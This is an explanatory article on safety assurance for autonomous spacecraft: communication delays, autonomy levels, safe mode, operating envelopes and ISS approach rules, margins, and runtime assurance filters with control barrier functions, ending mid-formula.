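# Safety assurance of autonomous systems in orbit

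## Why do spacecraft need to act without the ground?

Spacecraft autonomy is a spacecraft's ability to operate for some period without intervention from Earth, in routine conditions or after a fault. Nearly every satellite has a little autonomy. Onboard software keeps the solar panels facing the Sun, switches heaters on and off, and puts the craft into a protective configuration if something goes badly wrong. Fewer spacecraft also plan maneuvers, avoid other objects or approach a docking port without a person approving each step. Safety assurance is the work of showing with evidence that such functions are acceptably safe for a stated use.

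"The ground" means the people and equipment that run a mission from Earth. Antennas at ground stations receive telemetry, the measurements that a spacecraft transmits about its own condition. Flight controllers read the telemetry and decide which commands the antennas send back. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) observes that the number of objects in space is rising too fast for operators to staff a control room for each spacecraft, and that ground-station coverage is also lagging behind. More staff and antennas would ease that shortage, but they would do less to shorten the delay between an event on board and the arrival of a response from the ground, which is too long for some events.

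### From human intent to thrusters and wheels

A mission starts with a goal, such as photographing a coastline or docking with another satellite. Planning turns the goal into a list of activities with times and resources. Guidance computes the path or pointing direction the craft should follow for each activity. Navigation uses sensors such as star trackers and gyroscopes to estimate where the craft is and which way it faces. Control then compares this estimate with the intended path or direction and computes the forces and torques needed to correct the difference.

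Actuators supply those forces and torques. Thrusters expel gas to change the orbit or turn the craft. Reaction wheels are heavy wheels inside the craft. When a motor speeds one up, the craft turns the other way without using propellant.

Casasco (2026), who heads the European Space Agency's section for guidance, navigation and control (GNC) architecture, divides the GNC chain into three layers in *Current and future developments of on-board autonomy in GNC systems at ESA*. A supervisory layer selects goals and mission phases, working slowly and with simplified models. A middle layer generates the trajectory. The bottom layer keeps the spacecraft steady and tracks that trajectory.

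Low-level control is the oldest and most complete form of spacecraft automation, because keeping a spacecraft pointed correctly takes constant small corrections that no ground station could send in time. According to Casasco, the functions that agencies have historically put on board are timed command sequences, retries of critical sequences, navigation and control, and fault detection and recovery. *Space AI* (2025), a survey, adds power distribution, temperature regulation and the monitoring of telemetry trends. Planning has mostly stayed on Earth, and Casasco rates Europe's on-board planning techniques as still immature. The United States has flown one well-known exception, the satellite Earth Observing-1. Its software processed images on board, identified events such as volcanic eruptions and floods, and rescheduled the satellite's activities in response.

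### The parts of the response delay

The response delay is the time from an event on board to the execution of a ground command that answers it. It is a sum:

*T* = *t*(detection) + *t*(waiting for contact) + *t*(downlink) + *t*(human decision) + *t*(uplink) + *t*(execution)

Detection takes time because flight software should not react to every stray reading. The current European standard comes from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), a joint effort of space agencies and industry associations. *Space segment operability* (2025) forbids fault monitors of this kind to trigger on a single sample of a measured value. After detection, the craft may have to wait until a station comes into view. Then the telemetry travels down, people interpret it and choose a reply, and the command travels up. If people need longer than the contact lasts, the reply has to wait for the next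 contact, which adds a second wait to the total delay. Execution can also take an extra step, since ECSS suggests separate arm and fire commands for functions that could end the mission if they ran at the wrong moment.

No engineering can shorten the time a signal spends travelling at the speed of light. In low Earth orbit, up to about 2,000 km, the round trip takes between 1 and 14 milliseconds, according to *Toward Space-Based Public Key Systems* (2026). Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, gives round trips of about 0.24 seconds for geostationary orbit and 2.56 seconds for the Moon. The delay to Mars varies with the positions of the two planets. Space Academy lists 3 to 21 minutes one way, or roughly 6 to 42 minutes for the round trip. When the Curiosity rover landed there, news of each event took more than 13 minutes to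 reach Earth, according to ESA's *Spacecraft event time vs. Earth receive time*. A round trip to Jupiter takes over an hour.

Near Earth, communication with a spacecraft is delayed far more by waiting for a ground station to come into range than by the signal's travel time. *Enabling Near-realtime Remote Sensing via Satellite-Ground Collaboration of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) puts usable contact at about 5 minutes per pass in an orbit of about 95 minutes. Because the Earth turns beneath the orbit, the satellite may miss the station on its next lap. *Toward Space-Based Public Key Systems* allows for waits of up to 24 hours before a satellite passes over the same station again, about six million times the longest signal travel time in low orbit. A worldwide network of stations would shorten the wait, but it would be expensive, and deciding where to put the stations would be politically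 difficult.

Turyshev notes that in low orbit, command handling, video encoding, routing through ground networks and operational authorization all add more delay than signal propagation does.

In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) simulated a repair rover near the lunar south pole that must ask Earth before it removes a module from a live power unit, which permanently damages the connector. Each message takes 1.271 seconds to travel at light speed and 3 seconds for relay and processing, and flight controllers get 300 seconds to review the request. The total is 2 × (1.271 + 3) + 300, or about 308.5 seconds, of which light travel accounts for less than one percent. The 300 seconds are an assumption, and reviewing an unfamiliar fault could take far longer. The total also leaves out any wait for contact, which at this site could be far longer than all the other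 delays. On the date they chose, Earth drops below the rover's horizon and stays there for 13.4 days. In low Earth orbit, even a five-minute review would take up an entire pass over a ground station.

Under the ECSS standard, each mission sets a minimum response time for the ground, in hours, and the spacecraft must never need the ground to react faster than that. Critical phases have their own minimum. A deep-space craft should typically be able to operate normally without contact for 10 days plus the longest period in which the Sun blocks the link.

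A spacecraft needs to act on its own when harm could occur before the ground can respond. Controllers can take a week to deal with a failed camera, but a thruster stuck open can do harm before they respond, even in an orbit where signals take only a few milliseconds to reach the ground. Casasco lists planetary landing, close approach to another spacecraft and collision avoidance in low orbit among the cases where events can happen too fast for the ground to respond. Workload and cost are further reasons for autonomy, as in aerobraking, where a spacecraft lowers its orbit by dipping repeatedly into an atmosphere and controllers must plan pass after pass.

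### Automatic and autonomous behavior

NASA defines automation as the operation of a system by a pre-planned set of instructions, and autonomy as the capacity to achieve goals while operating independently of external control. Hobbs and colleagues adopt these definitions as a starting point. A timer that fires a thruster at a set time is automatic, while software that receives the instruction "hold position 200 meters behind the target" and works out the burns itself is autonomous.

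Much flight software falls between automation and autonomy. For example, a rule that turns the spacecraft toward the Sun when the battery runs low is a pre-planned instruction, but it responds to a situation that nobody scheduled. *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) describes a continuous scale from the automation of repetitive tasks to full independence. It places autonomy one step above control, which carries out what autonomy determines needs doing. The paper compares this to a robotic vacuum cleaner, where the vacuuming is done by ordinary machinery and the autonomy lies in choosing when and where to vacuum.

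None of this requires machine learning. Baker and Phillips say that many autonomous functions don't need anything as elaborate as an AI system, and Casasco emphasizes the same point on a slide. Most autonomy in orbit is conventional code with explicit rules. A learned controller, usually a neural network whose behavior comes from training, is one of several ways to carry out a step in the chain.

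Hobbs and colleagues describe autonomy as authority that humans delegate and limit. Delegated authority here means permission, given in advance, to take specified actions under specified conditions. A spacecraft may have software that can plan a maneuver but lack permission to fly it.

### Levels of autonomy

Scales of autonomy are meant to show which tasks the spacecraft does and which its human operators do. *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) sets out six levels modeled on those for cars.

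| Level | On board | On the ground |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Basic spacecraft controllability | Switches to safe mode after an anomaly; no other autonomy | Analyzes every situation and commands every action |
| 1: Ground systems assistance | Assesses its own condition and surroundings and reports them | Checks the assessment against other telemetry; still commands the craft |
| 2: Advanced assistance | Forecasts risks and proposes remedies | Evaluates, changes or approves the remedies and initiates any action |
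| 3: Partial automation | Carries out its own remedies for faults and risks; proposes plans for the mission | Approves mission plans; monitors the rest |
| 4: Full automation | Makes and carries out mission plans, then reports | Monitors on a regular schedule; shares in setting mission parameters |
| 5: Autonomous | Sets its own mission parameters too; reports on request | Looks in occasionally |

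The step from level 2 to level 3 matters most for safety because the spacecraft gains permission to act, even though its diagnostic software could be identical at both levels. Remedies no longer have to wait a full response delay, as they all do at level 2, and only the mission plans still do.

Baker and Phillips wrote the scale for lawmakers, officials and the public, and concede that its terms are loose and it gives designers little help. The scale also assigns one number to a whole spacecraft, although a single craft may handle power faults unaided and rely on the ground for every maneuver. A high number does not imply that the system is safe or mature, so Hobbs and colleagues separate levels of autonomy from levels of readiness and trust.

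The European ECSS scale has four levels. At E1, the ground runs normal operations in real time, and the craft stores commands only for safety purposes. At E2, the craft follows a schedule that the ground loaded earlier. At E3, it adapts to events by running stored procedures, and at E4, it replans its activities to reach goals. E1 and E2 are near the bottom of the Baker and Phillips scale because people on Earth wrote the commands. E4 is closest to level 4. The two scales match only roughly because the ECSS levels describe only normal operations, and the standard treats faults separately. An E2 satellite that replaces a failed unit with its spare without contacting the ground would show level 3 behavior in that one respect.

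### Safe mode and human supervision

Safe mode, the only autonomous function at level 0, is a minimal configuration that keeps a spacecraft powered, thermally stable and reachable while it waits for the ground to respond. ECSS requires that the spacecraft be able to stay in safe mode for much longer than the ground needs to react, and that the ground control its recovery. Safe mode therefore allows an urgent problem to wait for the ground, provided that waiting is safe, which it may not be during a maneuver.

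BepiColombo, a European-Japanese probe, is a recent example. Tangermann (2026), in *Distant Spacecraft Near Mercury Hit by Outage*, reports that the probe fired its thrusters on November 21, 2026 to enter orbit around Mercury. A software fault stopped the planned 37-minute burn after about 77 percent of the intended change in velocity. Controllers found the probe in safe mode only when contact resumed after a scheduled gap. Mercury had still captured it, and the team could begin its diagnosis with a stable spacecraft.

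An autonomous function has a human in the loop if a person must approve an action before the system takes it, and a human on the loop if the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. Level 2 keeps a human in the loop, and levels 4 and 5 put the human on the loop. Level 3 uses both arrangements, so a person approves mission plans and monitors the system's responses to faults.

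Delay weakens each form of human control differently. If approval comes late, a necessary action happens late or never. A late veto arrives after the action has happened, and a supervisor watching a Mars orbiter sees only what it has already done. For fast events, people therefore exercise most of their control beforehand, by choosing the limits and conditions under which the software may act. The European standard supports this by requiring that the ground be able to enable and disable each autonomous function individually. Turyshev recommends a similar approach for robots that would service orbital data centers. A person would approve the plan for a routine replacement, and the robot would then carry it out alone. Unfamiliar repairs would stay under remote control, with force limits and collision avoidance handled locally.

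### Assurance and the harms it addresses

An operator's confidence in a system can be too high or too low. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is the system's real competence given its authority and the consequences of its actions. Assurance concerns trustworthiness. It requires evidence that a function stays within its operating envelope, the set of states and actions within which engineers have shown it to be acceptably safe. Part of that evidence comes from qualification, which checks that a design meets its requirements, with margin, in the expected conditions. In certification, an authority audits the accumulated evidence. Both are difficult for space systems because laboratories on Earth cannot fully reproduce the environment, and a trial in orbit is expensive and can itself cause an accident.

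The most obvious harm is a collision with a passing satellite, a piece of debris or the craft that a servicing vehicle has come to help. Debris from an accident is also a harm, because it remains in orbit and threatens operators who had no part in the original decision. Hobbs and colleagues warn that one collision could cascade into more.

Loss of control means that a spacecraft's orientation or path no longer responds to commands. This can happen even in Earth orbit, where ESA's two Proba-3 satellites fly in formation to produce artificial eclipses. ESA's *Work ongoing to restore contact with Proba-3's Coronagraph* (2026) reports that an anomaly on one of them over the weekend of February 14–15, 2026 set off a chain reaction in which the craft gradually lost its orientation and failed to enter safe mode. Its solar panel turned away from the Sun, and contact ceased. Controllers received a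 signal after a month of silence, according to ESA's *We're back*. The team then patched the software fault and returned the pair to formation flying.

A mission is lost when the spacecraft can no longer achieve its goals. This does not necessarily endanger anyone else, and a satellite that works perfectly can still be a hazard to its neighbors. Protecting against one harm may cause another. An avoidance maneuver uses propellant that the mission needs, and switching to safe mode can interrupt a burn that the spacecraft cannot repeat.

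## How is a safe operating envelope drawn?

Engineers draw an operating envelope from a hazard analysis. They list the ways a mission could cause harm, trace each one to its causes, and judge how likely and how severe it would be. For each hazard that matters, they set a limit on a quantity that the spacecraft can measure or estimate. For a craft that inspects another satellite, the limits include a minimum distance between the two, to avoid a collision, and a minimum angle between the camera and the Sun, to avoid blinding the camera.

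The definition of harm depends on who sets the limits. *JERG-2-026*, the Japanese space agency's (JAXA's) safety standard for servicing satellites, covers collisions that would create debris and faults that would leave either spacecraft without the equipment it needs for safe disposal. It does not cover loss of the mission itself. The standard therefore leaves limits that only protect a camera to the operator, whereas limits on distance also protect other users of the orbit.

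### From hazards to limits

Two papers from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and its partners give unusually complete sets of limits. Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023), in *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, simulated a group of small craft inspecting a satellite in low Earth orbit. They adapted their limits from earlier safety requirements for automatic maneuvering and from AFRL's work on docking. Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*, simulated a single inspector and added its rotation, temperature and power.

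| Hazard | Quantity with a limit | Dunlap and colleagues, 2023 | Dunlap and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with the target | Distance between centers | At least 10 m | At least 15 m |
| Fast impact, or a fault close to the target | Speed, with a limit that shrinks with distance | 0.41 m/s at 100 m | 0.97 m/s at 100 m |
| Collision after a loss of thrust | Time for which free drift stays clear | 500 s | 500 s |
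| Straying from the work area | Distance from the target | At most 1,000 m | At most 800 m |
| Aggressive maneuvers | Speed along each axis | 1 m/s | 5 m/s |
| Sensor blinded by the Sun | Angle between sensor and Sun | At least 30° | At least 40° |
| Overheating | Temperature of one side | Not modeled | At most 10 °C |
| Flat battery | Stored energy | Not modeled | At least 1 kJ |
| Spinning too fast | Rotation rate about each axis | Not modeled | 2° per second |
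| Running out of propellant | Total change in velocity | 20 m/s | No limit |

Both columns describe a 12 kg craft in the same orbit, but the speed limit at 100 m from the target is more than twice as high in the later paper. The numbers are design choices that someone has to justify for each mission.

Some hazards lead to unexpected limits on position or time. The 2023 paper assumes that each inspector always faces the target, so to avoid looking at the Sun, the inspector must stay out of a cone on the target's shaded side, where the Sun would be in the background. In the 2024 paper, the battery limits how long the craft can keep its solar panels turned away from the Sun. The craft draws 15 watts and starts with 5 to 7 kJ, so without solar power it would reach the 1 kJ floor in about four to seven minutes.

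Limits can also conflict. Backing away from the target might require a turn that sweeps the camera across the Sun. Engineers therefore separate hard constraints, which the craft must never break, from soft constraints, which it may break when no available action satisfies them all. In their 2024 paper, Dunlap and colleagues handle soft constraints with slack variables, which measure how far a constraint is broken and which the software keeps as small as it can. People still have to decide in advance which constraints are soft.

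Propellant doesn't fit neatly into either group. A limit that simply shut off the thrusters would leave the craft unable to brake or steer, so it could no longer stay within any of the other limits. In the 2023 paper by Dunlap and colleagues, a backup controller takes over before the propellant allowance runs out and steers the craft onto a closed ellipse around the target, which needs no propellant to maintain. The craft may break some of the other limits there, but it keeps its distance from the target.

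### States that are safe now and states that can stay safe

A craft 50 m from its target and closing at 10 m/s has not yet broken a distance limit, but it soon will, because the thrusters in the AFRL simulations would need about 600 m to stop it. The 2023 paper therefore distinguishes two sets of states. The allowable set contains every state that currently meets the limits. The safe set is the part of the allowable set from which the craft can keep meeting them indefinitely with its available thrust. An operating envelope has to follow the boundary of the safe set, because a craft that waits until it reaches the allowable boundary to brake may be unable to stop in time.

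For a minimum distance, the gap between the two sets is the stopping distance. If a craft at range *r* must stop at *r*(min) and can brake at a constant rate *a*, its closing speed *v* must satisfy

*v*² ≤ 2*a*(*r* − *r*(min))

Suppose a servicer 100 m from its target must stop 20 m away and can brake at 0.001 m/s². Its closing speed may be at most √(2 × 0.001 × 80), or 0.40 m/s.

That figure assumes perfect sensors and thrusters. Suppose the true range could be 10 m shorter than measured, and the thrusters could deliver 20 percent less thrust than expected. In the worst case, the servicer has only 70 m to stop and can brake at 0.0008 m/s². The limit falls to √(2 × 0.0008 × 70), or about 0.33 m/s.

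If both errors occurred at 0.40 m/s, the servicer would need 100 m to stop but would have only 90 m before it reached the target. It would cross the 20 m line at about 0.22 m/s and reach the target at 0.13 m/s. At 0.33 m/s, it would stop in time even with both errors. If neither error occurred, it would stop about 45 m from the target, much farther away than safety required.

A conservative envelope forbids some safe states in order to exclude all the unsafe ones. Here, that means a slower approach. The envelope protects only against errors up to the size assumed when it was drawn. If the thrusters lost 40 percent of their force and the range error remained, the servicer would need more than the 90 m available to stop, even at 0.33 m/s.

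Speed limits that tighten as a spacecraft gets closer to its target are usually much stricter than stopping requires. At 100 m, the inspector in the 2023 paper could brake in time from about 3.7 m/s, but its speed limit there is 0.41 m/s. Dunlap and colleagues justify the lower figure by saying it reduces the risk of a fast collision and the risk if something fails. It also leaves more time to respond, since covering the remaining distance would take more than three and a half minutes at 0.41 m/s, compared with less than half a minute at 3.7 m/s.

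### Drifting without thrust

The stopping-distance rule assumes that the thrusters work, while passive safety covers thruster failure. *Trajectory Design and Guidance for Far-range Proximity Operations* (2024), which deals with debris-removal missions, calls a spacecraft point-wise safe if it is outside the keep-out zone at a given moment, and passively safe if it would also stay outside for a set time afterward in uncontrolled flight.

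Orbital drift can be counterintuitive. Imagine that a craft sits 100 m to one side of its target, at right angles to the plane of the target's orbit, with no motion relative to it. This looks like a safe place to wait, but the two craft are on slightly tilted orbits that cross twice per lap, and only steady thrust keeps them apart. If the thrust stops, the sideways distance changes as

*z*(*t*) = 100 cos(*nt*) meters

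where *n* is the rate at which the target goes around the Earth, 0.001027 radians per second in the AFRL papers. After 500 seconds the craft is still 87 m away, so it passes the drift test in both papers. After about 25 minutes it hits the target.

The stated drift time therefore matters as much as the distance. It is most useful when it exceeds the response delay, because people on the ground can then diagnose the fault and send a command before the craft drifts into danger. A drift time of 500 seconds is shorter than a craft in low orbit typically waits for contact with a ground station. According to both AFRL papers, only an infinite drift time would guarantee safety permanently.

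Planners can find the dangerous states by working backward from a region the craft must not enter. *Successive Convexification for Passively-Safe Spacecraft Rendezvous on Near Rectilinear Halo Orbit* (2025) does this for craft approaching Gateway, a station designed for lunar orbit. It computes every state from which a drifting craft would enter a forbidden region around the station within the safety period. The planned trajectory must avoid these states and stay inside an approach corridor, a cone with its tip at the station, so that the craft arrives from a known direction.

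Another method is to plan an escape. *Fast, Safe, and Propellant-Efficient Spacecraft Planning under Clohessy-Wiltshire-Hill Dynamics* (2016) requires that the approaching craft always be able to reach a circular orbit entirely above or below the keep-out zone, even after a stated number of thruster faults. In the paper's simplified model of orbital motion, the craft can then drift past the target indefinitely without entering the zone. Unlike passive safety, this method needs some thrusters to keep working after the fault.

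A craft that is going to dock must give up passive safety at some point, because a path that leads to contact does so with or without thrust. *A Comparative Study of MINLP and MPVC Formulations* (2025), which follows NASA's convention for approaches to the International Space Station, requires passive safety down to a set distance. Inside that distance it requires active safety, which means the craft could still avoid the station after losing a stated part of its thrust. Russian vehicles delay committing to a path that leads to contact by making several braking burns, so that a vehicle left drifting would miss the station, as *Automated and Manual Approach to Russian Orbital Station* (Chudinov, Murtazin and colleagues, 2023) explains.

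### The space station's rules

The International Space Station has the best-known approach rules in use. They took shape in the mid-1990s, when Europe and Japan proposed building their own cargo vehicles, according to the NASA slides *From Where did the Visiting Vehicle Requirements Come* (Lane, 2015). NASA needed rules that set clear limits for judging safety but left its partners free to design their own trajectories.

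The outer boundary is the approach ellipsoid, an egg-shaped region centered on the station. It measures 4 km along the station's direction of travel and 2 km in the other two directions, according to The Planetary Society's *International Space Station approach zones* and a figure caption in Reesman and Rogers's *Getting in Your Space* (2018). That paper's main text describes an ellipsoid twice as large, reaching 4 km both ahead of and behind the station, which looks like a mix-up between full and half lengths.

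The keep-out sphere is closer in, with a stated size of 200 m. This makes more sense as the radius than as the width, which is how The Planetary Society gives it, because the station is about as long as a football field and a sphere 200 m wide would end less than 50 m beyond its structure. A vehicle may enter the sphere only with approval and must then follow a defined approach corridor, though Reesman and Rogers mention exceptions for flights that survey the station.

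On final approach, a visiting vehicle generally stays at least 2 m from any part of the station. Vehicles that the station's robotic arm will catch must bring their capture fitting into a sphere roughly 30 cm across and hold it there for up to two minutes. By then the keep-out zone has shrunk to a thin layer around the station, so navigation has to be very accurate.

If an approach goes wrong, the vehicle makes a collision avoidance maneuver. Reesman and Rogers report that this maneuver must take the vehicle out of the ellipsoid within 90 minutes, about one orbit, and put it on a path that is passively safe for 24 hours. This gives controllers many opportunities to make contact and correct the problem.

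Drift errors help explain the kilometer scale of these rules. A small error in speed along the direction of travel changes how long a craft takes to complete an orbit, so the position error grows with each orbit. Under the standard equations for relative motion, the position shifts on average by three times the speed error multiplied by the elapsed time. An error of 5 mm/s becomes about 1.3 km after 24 hours. *Trajectory Design and Guidance for Far-range Proximity Operations* accounts for this drift in its passive-safety distance, because uncertainty is greater along the orbit than in the other directions.

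Lane presents the size of the ellipsoid as a compromise. A larger region gives more safety margin but takes up more space. If the region is too small, the vehicle lacks room to establish a radio link with the station and switch from long-range to short-range sensors, and a slight change in the analysis could turn a safe plan into an unsafe one. The corridors also reduce work because engineers need to analyze only the space that vehicles will use. Command of the operation changes hands at the boundary.

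### How engineers choose a margin

The 10 m range error and 20 percent thrust loss in the servicer example are worst-case margins. Engineers pick the largest error they consider credible for each quantity and assume all the errors occur together in the most harmful way. This method works without knowing how often errors happen, as long as the bounds are right.

The AFRL stopping rule applies the same thinking to orbital motion. In the 2023 paper, the braking that a craft can count on is

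*a* = *F*/*m* − 3*n*²*r* − 2*nv*

where *F*/*m* is what the thrusters provide, and the other terms are the largest accelerations that orbital motion could add at distance *r* and speed *v*. For the AFRL inspector, the deductions lower the available braking by about 6 percent, from 0.083 to 0.078 m/s².

In the AFRL orbit, the same formula is too pessimistic for the much weaker servicer in the stopping example. At 100 m and 0.40 m/s, the deductions add up to 0.0011 m/s², more than the servicer's thrusters can supply, so by this formula it could not count on braking at all. But the last term represents a force that acts at right angles to the craft's motion and would push it sideways without speeding it up. Worst-case margins can therefore rule out safe operations, especially when a craft has little thrust to spare. In geostationary orbit, where *n* is much smaller, the deductions amount to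 only about 6 percent of the thrust, and the simple stopping rule works well.

A chance constraint allows some risk of breaking a limit but requires the probability to stay at or below a risk budget, written *ε*. To apply it, the designer needs a distribution of errors with realistic probabilities for the rare large ones.

*Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Carer and Abdin, 2026) applies this idea to the inspection of a simulated navigation satellite. The inspecting craft moves between camera positions 50 m from the satellite's center and must stay out of a 30 m keep-out sphere. Each move consists of one burn and a coast of up to 30 minutes. The simulation adds random errors to the burns and to the craft's estimates of its position and velocity. One planned path came within 29.8 m of the center, just inside the sphere.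 With the errors included, the craft entered the sphere with a probability of 0.62. Testing the planned path alone gives only a pass or a fail and doesn't measure this probability.

The study then compared two ways of staying out of the sphere. A planner with a fixed margin treated the sphere as 5 m larger than it was, but still entered the actual sphere on 1.14 percent of moves. A learned controller, trained with a risk budget of 2 percent, entered it on 0.47 percent of moves and photographed about as much of the satellite. One weakness of the fixed margin is that it doesn't grow with coasting time, while position error does. Over 30 minutes, a velocity error of 5 mm/s, typical in this simulation, shifts the craft by roughly 9 m.

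The learned controller's advantage is smaller than it first appears. The controller used about 25 percent more propellant than the fixed-margin planner and needed about 25 moves instead of 19. Carer and Abdin tried only one fixed margin, and a wider one might have closed the gap. The rates also apply to single moves, so 0.47 percent is not the risk for a whole mission. If the moves were independent, the craft would enter the sphere at least once in about 11 percent of complete inspections with the learned controller and about 20 percent with the fixed margin. Even inside the sphere, the craft can be far from a collision, since the sphere is 60 m across and the satellite only 13 m. The budget also limits an average, so a single move can carry much more risk than the rest.

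Engineers can combine a probability with a worst case. *Passively Safe Convex Guidance for Cislunar Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026) does this for CAPSTONE 02, a mission in lunar orbit. It calculates an ellipsoid that contains the approaching craft's true position with 99 percent confidence, then checks that the point of the ellipsoid nearest the target stays outside the keep-out sphere during 48 hours of drift. The remaining 1 percent is not the probability of a collision, because most positions outside the ellipsoid are far from the target.

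Monte Carlo simulation tests an envelope by simulating the system many times under randomly chosen conditions. In the 2023 paper, Dunlap and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations of five inspector spacecraft, each lasting 500 seconds. When one central system checked the commands for all five craft, they stayed within every limit in every run. The paper's conclusion that such tests can verify safety for almost any state is too strong, because even with 2,000 independent runs, a system that fails 0.15 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of showing no failures. The runs also used the same simplified physics as the limits themselves, so they could not reveal an error in that physics.

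### When the model behind the envelope is wrong

Every method of setting margins depends on a model of the craft and its surroundings, and in the AFRL simulations one assumption failed. When Dunlap and colleagues repeated their 2,000 runs with each inspector checking only its own commands, about 9 percent failed. All of the failures involved a limit meant to keep each craft from pointing its sensor at the Sun when it looked at another inspector. The limit assumed that a craft could use its full thrust to stay out of the forbidden zone, but that thrust was not always available when several craft had conflicting limits to satisfy at once. Without this limit, all of the runs succeeded.

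The battery limit in the 2024 paper has a similar weakness. In the simulation, the Earth never blocks the Sun, but satellites in low orbit commonly spend half an hour or more of each orbit in shadow. At 15 watts, the craft would use 27 kJ in half an hour, several times what its battery holds at the start, so it could lose power even while obeying the pointing rule.

Two missions ran into trouble because the spacecraft had incorrect position data. One was DART, the Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology, which NASA launched in 2005 to approach and circle a communications satellite without human control. Reesman and Rogers recount that incorrect navigation data made it use too much propellant. Eleven hours into a 24-hour mission, DART detected that its tank was empty and began to retire, then collided with the satellite.

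Orbital Express, a 2007 demonstration by the US defense research agency DARPA, nearly had the same outcome. After a sensor computer failed on one of its two craft, the navigation software rejected new measurements and kept building on old ones, so its errors compounded. The craft could no longer reliably determine their distance, speed or orientation, and only careful work by ground controllers prevented a collision.

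A wider keep-out zone would not have solved either problem, because a craft with a wrong estimate of its position can be inside the zone while its software calculates that it is outside. The envelope therefore also needs to set a minimum navigation quality, so that the craft stops or withdraws when its estimate becomes unreliable. Reesman and Rogers recommend building such go/no-go decisions into the flight software, so that a craft can respond to a failed sensor even when it has no contact with the ground.

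## How is a controller kept inside the envelope in flight?

An envelope defined on the ground protects a spacecraft only if something on board enforces it. For complicated controllers, it is rarely practical to prove in advance that they will never command anything unsafe. In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) point out that formal proofs about neural networks still work only for small sets of states and short periods.

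Runtime assurance avoids the need for such a proof. It uses an independent onboard mechanism to check commands from the primary controller (the software that carries out the mission) and change or replace unsafe ones. The primary controller can then be experimental or aggressive, or even a human pilot. Engineers still have to show that the checking mechanism works, but it is usually much smaller and simpler than the primary controller.

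### From proposed command to thruster

The process repeats in every control cycle, which might last a second. Sensors estimate the craft's state, such as its distance from a target and its closing speed. The primary controller uses this estimate to propose a command. A monitor then tests whether the command would keep the craft in the safe set, the states from which it can continue to meet its limits. If the command passes, it goes to the thrusters unchanged. If it fails, the intervention mechanism sends a different command. Engineers often call the monitor and the intervention mechanism together a filter.

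After a filter intervenes, it may return control a second later or keep it. Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, describe four stages of protection. Plan A is the primary controller. Plan B is a filter that intervenes only as long as necessary. Plan C is a backup controller that takes over after a fault, or when an operator wants time to investigate odd behavior, and keeps control until the craft meets a stated condition. Plan D is a last resort such as safe mode. Plans C and D are latched, meaning the primary controller doesn't regain control as soon as its commands look safe again.

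### Four types of filter

Filters differ in how they test a command. An explicit monitor uses a formula for the boundary of the safe set, which engineers work out on the ground. The servicer's stopping rule, which compares speed with remaining distance, is one such formula. An implicit monitor simulates what would happen if a backup controller took over after the proposed command, and accepts the command only if the simulated path stays within the limits.

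They also differ in how they intervene. A switching filter either passes the proposed command or substitutes the backup controller's. An optimizing filter searches for the safe command closest to the proposed one. Combining the two kinds of monitor with the two kinds of intervention gives four types.

Explicit monitors need little computing on board, but for a complicated craft the formula may be impossible to find or may cover only a small part of the true safe set. Implicit monitors need no formula but must run simulations in flight. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a compromise that stores facts about each backup controller before deployment, then uses them to construct a safe region for current conditions. Constructing the region took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most, in a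 control cycle of 50 milliseconds.

A filter can also check choices from a fixed menu, such as taking images, recharging or transmitting, and is then called a shield. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) constructs one for an Earth-observing satellite. The shield could guarantee safe operation from 59.6 percent of the states in its model, while from another 20.4 percent no available action could guarantee it. In 1,000 simulated flights of up to 10 orbits, every satellite with the shield survived and every satellite without it failed, typically because it ran out of power. The unshielded choices must have been very poor, so the result doesn't show how much a shield would help a competent planner.

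### The docking comparison

Dunlap and colleagues tested all four types of filter on the same simulated docking. A 12 kg craft started 9.85 km from a satellite in low Earth orbit, with up to 1 newton of thrust along each axis. Its primary controller steered it toward the target and ignored every limit, so the filters had to correct it often. They enforced a cap of 10 m/s along each axis and a total speed limit that fell as the craft approached, to 0.61 m/s at 100 m and 0.2 m/s at contact.

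Without a filter, the craft broke the limits. All four filters kept it safe, but they differed in behavior and computing time. The table shows each filter's average computing time over 100 simulations, as a multiple of the fastest filter's average.

| Type of filter | Behavior | Relative computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit, switching | Held the craft at the limit | 1.00 |
| Explicit, optimizing | Intervened gradually and kept the craft off the limit | 3.25 |
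| Implicit, switching | Alternated rapidly between the two controllers | 11.31 |
| Implicit, optimizing | Looked the same as the explicit optimizing filter | 13.33 |

Rapid alternation, or chattering, is a problem because real thrusters may not be able to follow it. Dunlap and colleagues recommend explicit filters wherever engineers can define the safe set, and switching filters where computing power is limited. For real operations they prefer optimizing filters, which interfere less and handle several limits at once better.

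The comparison probably understates how much computing implicit filters need, because its filters simulated only five seconds ahead. That was enough because all the limits were on speed, and the craft could obey them by braking as soon as it reached one. A filter that had to protect a keep-out zone would need to simulate the whole stop, which would take two minutes from 10 m/s, and this would require more computing in every cycle.

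### Control barrier functions

Most optimizing filters use a control barrier function. This is a function of the state, written *h*, that is non-negative inside the safe set and negative outside it. The filter accepts only commands that satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

where d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which *h* changes and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. Far inside the safe set, *h* is large and may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at the boundary, where *h* is zero, it may not fall at all. Even if *h* always falls as fast as the rule permits, it shrinks exponentially toward zero without crossing it.

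Among the commands that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the primary controller's request, *u*(desired):

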